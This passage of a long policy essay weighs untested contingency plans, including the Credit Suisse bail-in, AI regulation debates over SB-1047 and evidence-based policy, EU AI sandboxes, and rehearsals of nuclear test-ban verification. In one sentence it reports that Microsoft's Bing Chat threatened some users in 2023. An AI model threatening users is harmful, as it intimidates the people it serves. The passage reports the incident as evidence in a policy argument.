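Bank regulators wrote their untested plans after the financial crisis of 2008, when governments used public money to save large banks because they feared the effects of letting them fail. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, wrote an international standard for "resolution", which means managing a failed bank so that its essential services continue and its investors bear the losses. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the standard in 2011. For the largest banks, the main tool is bail-in.

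Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion. It owes $85 billion to depositors and $9 billion to holders of bonds issued for use in a bail-in. The remaining $6 billion belongs to its shareholders. The bank then loses $7 billion on bad loans, so its assets are worth $93 billion and it owes $94 billion.

The authorities would act over a weekend, while markets are closed. They first value the bank to find out how much it has lost. They cancel the old shares, which absorbs $6 billion of the loss, and reduce the bonds by the remaining $1 billion. The bondholders then exchange their other $8 billion of claims for new shares. On Monday the bank reopens with assets of $93 billion, deposits of $85 billion and $8 billion of capital. The former bondholders own it, and the depositors have lost nothing.

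A real bail-in is much harder to carry out. Officials have to establish who holds the bonds while investors keep trading them, and investors abroad may have bought them under foreign law. The authorities usually act on the parent company alone so that subsidiaries in other countries can keep operating, but foreign regulators still need to recognize the action. Even if the reopened bank has ample capital on paper, customers can withdraw money faster than it can sell its assets, so a central bank must be ready to lend. The new managers then have to fix whatever made the bank fail.

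### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse was one of the global banks for which regulators had prepared such a plan. In the first half of October 2022, after rumors on social media that it was insolvent, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it had 230 billion francs of cash and easily sold assets.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had started intensive talks with foreign authorities that summer. Over the following months it valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order for a bail-in, and cut the time it would need to carry one out to five days, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

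A second run began on March 15, 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. By Saturday, March 18, foreign authorities had near-final documents for the bail-in. On Sunday the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse instead.

The two options treated investors differently. Investors fared worst with Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, whose contracts provided for a write-off if the bank received public support.

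| | Prepared bail-in | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| AT1 bonds, 16 billion francs | Wiped out | Wiped out |
| Other bail-in bonds | Become shares | Left alone |
| Owner on Monday | Former bondholders | Still its shareholders, until the sale to UBS closed in June |
| New central bank lending | 100 billion francs, under an emergency law | Up to 200 billion francs, under an emergency law |

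The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. UBS gave up the guarantee in August, and Credit Suisse repaid the publicly backed loans, so taxpayers lost no money. But AT1 bondholders had lost their whole investment, while shareholders, who come last when a bank is liquidated, kept part of theirs.

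### Whether an unused plan passed its test

The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because the framework had given the Swiss authorities an "executable alternative". Its review found no material obstacle to the bail-in, and the foreign authorities involved confirmed that they were ready. FINMA said that it would have gone ahead with the bail-in if the merger talks had failed that Sunday. Credit Suisse would have reopened with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require.

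Critics reply that a plan set aside the first time anyone needed it has not been shown to work. Restoy (2024), in *Post-turmoil bank failure management*, reports that the Swiss authorities considered a massive bail-in risky and feared that, if it failed, they might have to liquidate the bank's Swiss business. Carstens (2024), in *A test of resolve*, supports the framework but says that "a full bail-in strategy remains untested." Neither was a hostile outsider, since Carstens then headed the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Restoy chaired its institute for financial supervisors. The FSB was reviewing a framework it had written.

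The critics are right about effectiveness. The FSB has good evidence that the plan was coherent and that officials could prepare it, but "executable" means only that they could have carried out the steps. The people who knew the plan best preferred something else, but that counts against it only a little, because UBS could offer nervous customers a trusted owner, which no bail-in could do.

A bail-in may also have been the wrong remedy for this failure. On the evening of March 15, FINMA and the Swiss central bank confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements. Customers were leaving because they didn't trust the bank, and four days later it was no longer viable because it was short of cash. A bail-in supplies capital, which many banks lacked in 2008. A 44% capital ratio might have reassured customers, or they might have decided to avoid any bank that needed such drastic treatment.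 Clarke's account of managers who compare a new disaster to a familiar one fits this case fairly well.

Carstens argues that the AT1 write-off at least shows that a large debt write-down is possible without serious disruption. But it is limited evidence that a full bail-in would go as smoothly. Two days before the announcement, the bonds' market value had already fallen to about 5 billion francs, so investors had already taken more than two-thirds of the loss. The prepared plan would have converted over 50 billion francs of investors' claims and required officials to issue new shares across several legal systems. The legality of the write-off is also disputed. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court held that FINMA had ordered it unlawfully, and FINMA said it would appeal.

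The plan had another gap that officials could see in advance. Switzerland had drafted but not passed a law to let its central bank lend to a bank in resolution with a government guarantee, so even the prepared bail-in depended on emergency legislation that weekend. Restoy also criticizes the planners for concentrating on a single strategy. They had not prepared to sell the bank as part of a resolution, although Restoy thinks they could have used their resolution powers to do something largely similar to the UBS deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders would then have received nothing, and UBS's shareholders would have kept their vote. He recommends that planners prepare several options rather than "a rigid playbook."

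Even so, the plan did more than reassure people. Restoy and the FSB both found that the preparation helped officials manage the failure. The officials had recent valuations and working contacts abroad, and they could fall back on the bail-in if UBS withdrew. Alyeska had no comparable fallback when its barge was out of service.

### Work on bail-in since 2023

The Financial Stability Board has since concentrated on making bail-in easier to carry out. According to its *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), experience points to "execution gaps rather than policy gaps", and the board planned no major changes to its standards for 2026. It set up a task force of resolution and market authorities to work on securities law, recognition of bail-ins abroad, and the mechanics of exchanging bonds for shares. In November 2025 it published a paper, based on real cases, on transferring all or part of a failed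 bank to a buyer. It also planned to review in 2026 how governments provide emergency funding to banks in resolution.

Some of its members went further. The European Union's Single Resolution Board issued guidance in September 2025 on how banks should test their plans and follow up on the results. The Swiss government proposed preparing more resolution options and requiring banks to arrange collateral for central bank loans in advance. These are sensible responses to what went wrong in March 2023.

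Testing can show whether a bank can value itself in five days or has its collateral ready, but not whether customers will return on Monday morning. Until a global bank goes through a full bail-in, the FSB can't be sure that the remaining problems are only problems of execution.

### Whether failures are just easier to remember

Clarke's cases don't show that untested plans usually fail. Of the plans from his work discussed here, only Alyeska's was tested by the disaster it was written for. Nobody has had to deliver mail after a nuclear war or evacuate Long Island because of an accident at Shoreham. Those plans look absurd, and perhaps they were, but we can judge them only by reading them.

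Failures also attract more attention than successes. Suppose 100 untested plans are used in the emergencies they were written for, and 80 work tolerably well. If researchers write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, they will cover ten failures and four successes. A reader would conclude that such plans fail 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

After a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) reported that Clarke describes most corporate contingency plans as fantasy documents. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press that year, he wrote that BP had very likely assumed shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he admitted that he did not yet have definitive details. He may well have been right, but almost any plan will look like a fantasy after a disaster has overwhelmed it. A stronger test would be to use the theory to sort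 good plans from bad ones before a disaster, then see how they perform.

Clarke doesn't claim that planning is useless, and Guillén notes that the book includes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Guillén finds the book unclear on whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse by causing organizations to relax, but suspects the latter. Alyeska's decision to give its spill team other work fits that suspicion, though the company may have relaxed because of its clean record rather than its plan.

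Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* that a good plan doesn't guarantee a good response and a poor plan doesn't always lead to a bad one, because so much else affects what happens. The fishers at Sawmill Bay succeeded even though the official plans gave them no role. If Eriksson and McConnell are right, a single success or failure is weak evidence of a plan's quality.

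A few designs seem to have worked at first use. The Swiss scheme for publicly guaranteed central bank lending existed only as a draft law before March 2023. The government put it into force over a weekend, and Credit Suisse borrowed under it and had repaid everything by the end of May. The loans weren't solely responsible for this outcome, because the takeover by UBS also calmed customers.

The Millennium bug is a larger example. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared these would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent years preparing, and very little went wrong. *Preparing for the Future*, a 2000 article by the crisis researchers Boin and Lagadec, calls this a "quite unexpected success" and suggests that either the world was better prepared than theory would predict or the bug was never capable of causing a crisis. Engineers did have one advantage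 over Alyeska, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke.

Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing the plans before knowing the results. They could take every oil spill plan that regulators approved in a given year, record its commitments, and follow each plan until a spill occurred. Global banks fail too rarely for such a study to produce an answer soon. Oil spills are more frequent. Clarke wrote in 1989 that the world could expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons every year.

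## The dispute over acting before the evidence is in

People arguing about AI law often fail to separate evidence that a risk exists from evidence that a remedy works. In Alaska, everyone accepted that a tanker could hit a reef, but they lacked evidence that Alyeska could keep its promise to recover half of a large spill at sea.

Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence of the risk was strong, but there was almost no evidence that labels would work, because no country had yet tried them. With AI, there is sometimes more evidence for a remedy than for the risk it addresses. OpenAI's account of stopping a model within 35 seconds is modest evidence for part of a remedy, even to someone who doubts that anyone will ever need it.

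More research on AI models would help a legislator who doubts the danger, but finding out whether a duty officer can act on an incomplete report requires an exercise or a pilot.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international panel of scientists on the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Measures are unnecessary when governments misjudge the risk and ineffective when they misjudge the remedy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's cybersecurity risks. The evidence for other dangers, especially from future models, consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

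### The objections to SB-1047

California's SB-1047 would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to the bill in a letter of August 7, 2024, to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and she thought the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, for which she saw ample evidence. She also objected that the bill relied on federal and industry guidance that did not yet exist, and on tests that nobody had standardized.

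Eight House Democrats from California then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, as Roll Call (2024) reported. In their letter, which GovTech quoted, they predicted "very little public safety benefit." Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time." But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

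Lofgren's doubts about the remedy were well founded. The Georgetown study of five AI proposals, including SB-1047, found the same unfinished standards and a shortage of reliable auditors. But she also made untested predictions in her letter. She wrote that kill switches would "decimate" the businesses built around AI models, because no entrepreneur would rely on a system that its developer could turn off. She may be right, but claims about a law's costs should meet the same high standard of evidence as claims about its benefits.

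Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for acting. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. His main objection was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to cover, so it would have applied strict rules to a large model doing basic tasks and missed a small, specialized model that was more dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, which is close to Clarke's complaint about fantasy documents.

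Newsom wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would work with him on that analysis. It could help lawmakers choose which models to cover, but it would not show whether officials could enforce the law.

In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on empirical evidence. He also complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

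### Policy that produces evidence

In July 2025, Li and nineteen other researchers made a more developed case for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. They wanted scientific understanding to guide policy and policy to help produce evidence faster, but they did not ask governments to wait.

Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials mostly rely on randomized trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also use forecasts from theory. The researchers argued that evidence for AI policy should be both credible and useful for deciding what to do. They therefore recommended studying marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would have given, its marginal risk is small, however alarming the answer. Evidence about each step of an attack can also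 show where to intervene. For biological weapons, controls on the sellers of biological materials might work whether or not attackers use AI.

The researchers pointed out that AI policy has no established equivalent of GRADE, a system used in medicine to rate the certainty of a body of evidence from high to very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results, or patients who differ from those the decision is about.

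The evidence for the halt scheme would probably rate very low, because it consists mainly of one cooperative company withdrawing two models. But GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A medical panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients are likely to die without it. Under a similar system for AI, legislators could enact a poorly tested law without overstating the evidence for it.

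The *Science* proposals would mostly make companies reveal more. Developers would test models with outside help before releasing them, and would tell both the public and the government about their safety practices. Governments would monitor harms after release and protect researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its models in good faith. The proposals also include future work on if-then rules, which specify in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise may still agree on how to respond if it does.

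These are governance designs too, and some have little evidence behind them. For incident reporting, the researchers cited the 2022 cyber incident law as successfully dealing with problems that AI also presents. But nobody has yet put that law's reporting duty into practice.

### The reply from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

Five months before the *Science* article, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They were responding to Newsom, Lofgren and an earlier statement by seventeen of the same twenty researchers.

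They argue, in part, that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. They can detect when a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to find and often remains after the usual corrections.

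Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the formula for runs of success.

They also distrust some of the people asking for evidence. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and their 2024 statement did not disclose those ties. The *Science* article did list its authors' outside interests.

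Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had also tried to delay regulation by asking for more research. Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations without attribution and ask readers to guess the source of each. One came from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, another from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and the third from Lofgren and her colleagues in 2024.

The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The doctor was disputing evidence against smoking that was already strong by 1965. The evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties was much thinner in 2024. In a passage very similar to the quotation, Lofgren's August 7 letter discusses limits on openly released models. She supported it with a federal report from the previous month, which advised the government to monitor such models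 but not restrict them for now. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging this varied group from quotations out of context.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

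This answers part of Newsom's objection to thresholds based on cost and computing power. A poorly chosen threshold for banning models could do a lot of damage, but one for registering them would mainly make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. The halt scheme contains both sorts of rule. By this reasoning, Congress could require incident reports now and use them to decide whether the shutdown power is worth having.

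### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems. Developers would also have to document:

- what each system is for, and basic facts such as its scale
- their own risk assessments, and those of independent assessors
- their plans for reducing risks to society
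- how people use the system after release, and with what effects
- their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures

The remaining goals cover public access to redacted documents, court comparisons between developers, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

The documents are supposed to change behavior as well as inform the government. At present, a company that writes down a danger creates evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer can use against it, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about this. If every developer had to keep such records, staying silent would no longer be an option. A court could also compare a defendant's precautions with those of its competitors, so a developer with unusually weak precautions would be more likely to lose. Casper and colleagues expect developers to improve their precautions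 as a result.

They checked how many of the fifteen goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed, in full or part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

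No jurisdiction had fully met the goal of independent risk assessments, and none had given courts the power to compare developers' documents. A goal counted as met if the institution or rule existed, whether or not it had produced useful evidence.

Paperwork can fail, as the Nimrod's safety case and Alyeska's spill plan did. Lawyers would probably write many of the documents that Casper and colleagues want, with future lawsuits in mind. The proposals also depend on someone having the time and skill to read the documents and the power to act on them. Casper and colleagues make a convincing case that mandatory documents would reveal more about risks than companies volunteer, but they offer much less evidence that the documents would make developers more careful.

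The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Lofgren and Eshoo supported whistleblower protection and public reporting, and the *Science* researchers wanted disclosure, monitoring and independent testing. The serious disagreement is over substantive rules, such as a required kill switch.

### What companies cite when they write to regulators

If AI companies want policy based on evidence, they can submit evidence whenever a US agency asks for public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what commenters cited.

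They found 40 federal proposals and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the citations and checked the results against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

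| Type of commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, mostly to websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may be leaving the formal arguments to their associations.

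Of all citations to research, 42% were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. Preprints were common among commenters of every type. Over half of the organizations cited their own work at least once, but 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

These results are evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature in their comments. Tran and colleagues also say that the shortage of citations conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they think may be a delaying tactic. That conclusion is weaker, because a company can describe its own tests without citing anything, and the websites it cites may include serious technical reports. The companies that commented may also not be the ones calling for more evidence.

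The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, so their figures don't separate citations about AI's dangers from citations about whether a proposed rule would work. Someone could sort a sample by hand. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the evidence changed any rules, but they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

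### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a government can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have organized their lives and businesses around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, early regulators of the car could not have foreseen that it would lead to suburbs where people can't live without one, and once those suburbs were built, they could not simply be removed.

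Laws have the same problem. Congress could rewrite the halt scheme easily today, when nobody knows how it would perform. Congress would have more evidence after ten years of operation, but by then companies would have built their compliance departments around the existing text and courts would have interpreted it.

Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do less damage. Sunset clauses, mandatory reviews and regulatory sandboxes are all meant to make correction easier, and each would reveal something different about an untested design.

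Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters have to make the case for the law again, which gives them a reason to collect evidence, but the clause doesn't produce any. If incidents that call for a halt order happen at random about once every five years, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in the first five years. Legislators would then have to decide on renewal with little more evidence than they started with.

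Renewal can also become routine. Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A company that expects a law to lapse may put off the expensive work of complying with it, which would make the law look worse than it is.

A mandatory review keeps the law in force and requires someone to report on how it is working. A good review could show whether companies file reports, whether officials read them and how long decisions take. It works best if the law specifies the data to collect from the start, because a reviewer can't reconstruct response times that nobody recorded. The agency that runs a scheme is a poor choice of reviewer, and a legislature can ignore the findings. Some reviews never happen, such as the IETF's yearly review of stalled specifications.

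Frequent revision also has drawbacks. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation", which makes the rules less stable for the companies that have to follow them.

### Europe's AI sandboxes

*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space where companies test new products in real-world conditions before selling them. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial technology in 2016. According to the Norwegian site Europalov, companies learn how the law applies to their products, and officials learn which rules need changing.

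The AI Act requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) gives the original deadline as August 2, 2026. An amending law in 2026 moved it to August 2, 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The European Commission finished consulting on a draft of the detailed rules for AI regulatory sandboxes at the end of 2025. It had still not adopted the rules in spring 2026, so governments had to design their sandboxes and train staff without them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025) reports that small companies would take part for free under the draft, while authorities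 could recover their costs from larger ones. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) adds that the draft would admit only systems not yet on the market, and that each participant would agree a plan with the authority covering objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards.

The technical standards that are supposed to spell out what the Act requires of high-risk systems are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Until those standards exist, an authority can help a company interpret the Act, but neither can test much of the detail that later companies will have to follow.

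A working sandbox would be a good test of coherence, because a company with a real product will soon find a requirement that makes no sense for it. It would also show whether officials can apply the rules. But if an authority relaxes a rule for participants, it learns less about how that rule would work in normal use, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act lets authorities relax rules.

A sandbox is a poor test of evasion because companies join voluntarily and know that officials are watching, so those with something to hide will probably stay away. Marcelin's paper also warns that some countries may give their authorities fewer resources than others, and that companies might deliberately pick less strict sandboxes. A lenient authority would then have the most participants and the fewest reported problems, which could easily look like success.

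In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in areas that EU law does not already cover. They would not be binding, so they may do little about uneven standards.

The new timetable leaves four months between the deadline for opening a sandbox and December 2, 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems take effect. That is too little time for most companies to finish a trial and for the Commission to change the rules in response. Countries that open their sandboxes early could make better use of the time by having two national authorities assess the same system separately, like the two audit firms, to find out which parts of the Act need clearer guidance.

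## Whether an institution can be rehearsed before it exists

The strongest evidence that people can rehearse an institution before it exists comes from the seismologists who worked on a ban on nuclear tests. In 1976, twenty years before governments had a treaty to sign, they began designing a system for catching violators, and they later tested it in three worldwide trials. European governments, by contrast, can open AI sandboxes because the AI Act is already law.

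### Control posts that nobody built

An underground explosion shakes the ground much like an earthquake, so distant seismographs can record it. In July 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests this way. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with about ten sensors. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), such a system would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to look into the rest, which Soviet experts put at 20 a year and American experts at 100. Settling that disagreement would have required a working network, but the control posts were never built.

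Experts kept meeting in Geneva until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference there created one on July 22, 1976, and called it the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both military blocs and from neutral countries. They had to specify a network of stations, a way to send the data, and centers to analyze it.

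The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. Level II was mainly the recorded waveform, which took up much more space, so stations would send it only on request. In small trials in 1978, analysts read the measurements off paper records by eye, and national centers sent them by telex over the network that weather services used.

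### Three tests of a seismic network

The first large test, in 1984, was limited to Level I data, most of which still traveled over the weather network. It tested the reporting system, but the analysts at the data centers had only other people's measurements to work with. In 1987 the group agreed on a second test that would include the waveforms.

That test collected data for 42 consecutive days in the spring of 1991. Sixty stations in 34 countries reported to four experimental centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, and more than 100 people worked at the national centers. The group's members were frank about what went wrong in a preliminary evaluation, which the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published two months later.

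Fewer than 2% of 36,000 messages had formatting errors, but about 20% of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and the centers received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. The final lists of events generally came out a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. Analysts could match fewer than half of the signals to an event. About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America thinly.

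The four centers also disagreed, even though they followed the same rules and compared their results every day. Only about 40% of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four.

For the third test, the group replaced the four centers with one in Arlington, Virginia. It no longer had to reconcile four lists, but it lost a useful check. The group also divided the stations into a primary network and a larger auxiliary one. Full-scale operation began on January 1, 1995.

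| | Second test, 1991 | Third test, after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Countries supplying data | 34 | 45 |
| Stations | 60 | 42 primary, 85 auxiliary |
| Data centers | Four | One |
| Length | 42 days of data | Continuous, until February 2000 |
| Main weaknesses | Late data, uneven coverage, centers that disagreed | Uneven coverage, imprecise locations, some poor data links |

*Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper by the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, covers the first year of a trial monitoring system for a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). It judged that a single center could handle the expected volume of data and analyze it on time. The system had to process about ten times as much data as any existing seismic network. But the center needed duplicates of its key equipment, since the design called for at least 99% reliability. Recruiting countries had been harder and slower than the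 group expected, and after a year the system had only 42 of the 58 planned primary stations.

NORSAR also concluded that organizers should plan the evaluation before anyone builds the system, and give the job to experts who know the system well but don't run it. This lesson applies well beyond seismology.

### How much the tests influenced the treaty

Governments negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the third test was under way. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for its whole existence and Mykkeltveit helped to plan the third test, so their account is not neutral. But the station lists support it, since most of the primary stations that negotiators proposed for the treaty's network were already taking part in the test.

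The prototype center in Arlington kept running until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events. Its software then moved to the treaty organization's center in Vienna in stages, the last in early 2002. Because the new system also employed some of the people the prototype center had trained, it is hard to say exactly when the rehearsal became the institution.

The Vienna system has since detected all six of the nuclear tests North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017. By late 2021 the organization had certified 303 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities.

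Thirty years after the United Nations adopted the treaty, it is still not in force, because 44 countries named in it must ratify it and some have not. The seismologists could show governments that the network would work, but a government's decision to give up nuclear testing also depends on many other things.

The tests also provided little evidence about evasion, because most of the events were natural earthquakes rather than concealed explosions. A government might set off a small bomb in a way that muffles its signal, a problem that a Stockholm research institute had described in 1969. The tests did not even cover telling explosions from earthquakes. The 1991 evaluation called this crucial for governments and noted that the group had not yet addressed it.

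Under the treaty, the center in Vienna distributes data, and each member government decides for itself whether an event looks like a violation. Norway has at least practiced making that judgment. Its parliament decided in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were in force, so NORSAR sends the government its own assessment of suspicious events.

### An experiment with two real bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union rehearsed a different kind of verification in 1988. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US had not ratified it. The Reagan administration doubted that distant seismographs could measure an explosion accurately enough, and preferred to lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

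In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let its rival's scientists work beside a nuclear weapon at a secret site. A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

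Two successful visits are weak statistical evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above about 78%. But people had doubted that such visits were possible, and one success is enough to show that they are. A rehearsal can refute the claim that something can't be done, but showing that it can be done reliably takes far more repetitions. These visits are also limited as evidence of reliability because both hosts wanted the measurement to succeed.

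### Practicing for an inspection that nobody can order

The comprehensive test ban also allows inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers where a suspicious event took place. In 1996 NORSAR wrote that considerable work remained before the monitoring network could locate events that precisely on every continent. If the estimated location is less precise than that, inspectors could spend weeks searching the wrong area.

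Nobody can order an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until the treaty is in force. The treaty's preparatory commission has therefore held large field exercises, including ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, inspectors spent about five weeks looking for traces of a simulated nuclear explosion while other participants played the officials of a fictional country.

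An exercise like this can show whether the radiation detectors survive the heat and whether the team can agree with its hosts on where to drive. But it starts after the hardest decision, because the organizers assume the inspection has already been approved. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to vote for it, some of them against the wishes of an ally.

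### Looking for chemical weapons at an air force depot

In 1984 the United States proposed that a ban on chemical weapons should include challenge inspections. One government could demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, at any time, and the other could not refuse. In *Still Rudderless*, Smithson calls this "nothing short of revolutionary" for its time. The proposal also alarmed people with secrets to keep, from chemical companies to the armed forces.

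Governments responded by running trial inspections on themselves. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists 13 reports on such inspections over the preceding year. New Zealand, Iran and Spain each submitted one, and Poland and the Soviet Union submitted one jointly.

Germany held its first trial challenge inspection in August 1989, at an air force ammunition depot of about 150 hectares. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a team of five: two chemical weapons specialists, two safety experts and an expert on how depots work. An officer played the observer from the accusing country.

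The inspectors questioned the commander, toured the site by bus and then walked around the offices and workshops. They paid attention to indirect signs, such as the staff's protective clothing, the treatment of liquid waste and stunted plants. To their surprise, it was fairly clear from the administrative area, before they had opened any ammunition stores, that the depot did not handle nerve gas. Handling it would require rescue equipment and a suitable medical station, and the depot evidently had neither the equipment nor the habits needed for such work. They spent little time on the ammunition and stopped after about six hours.

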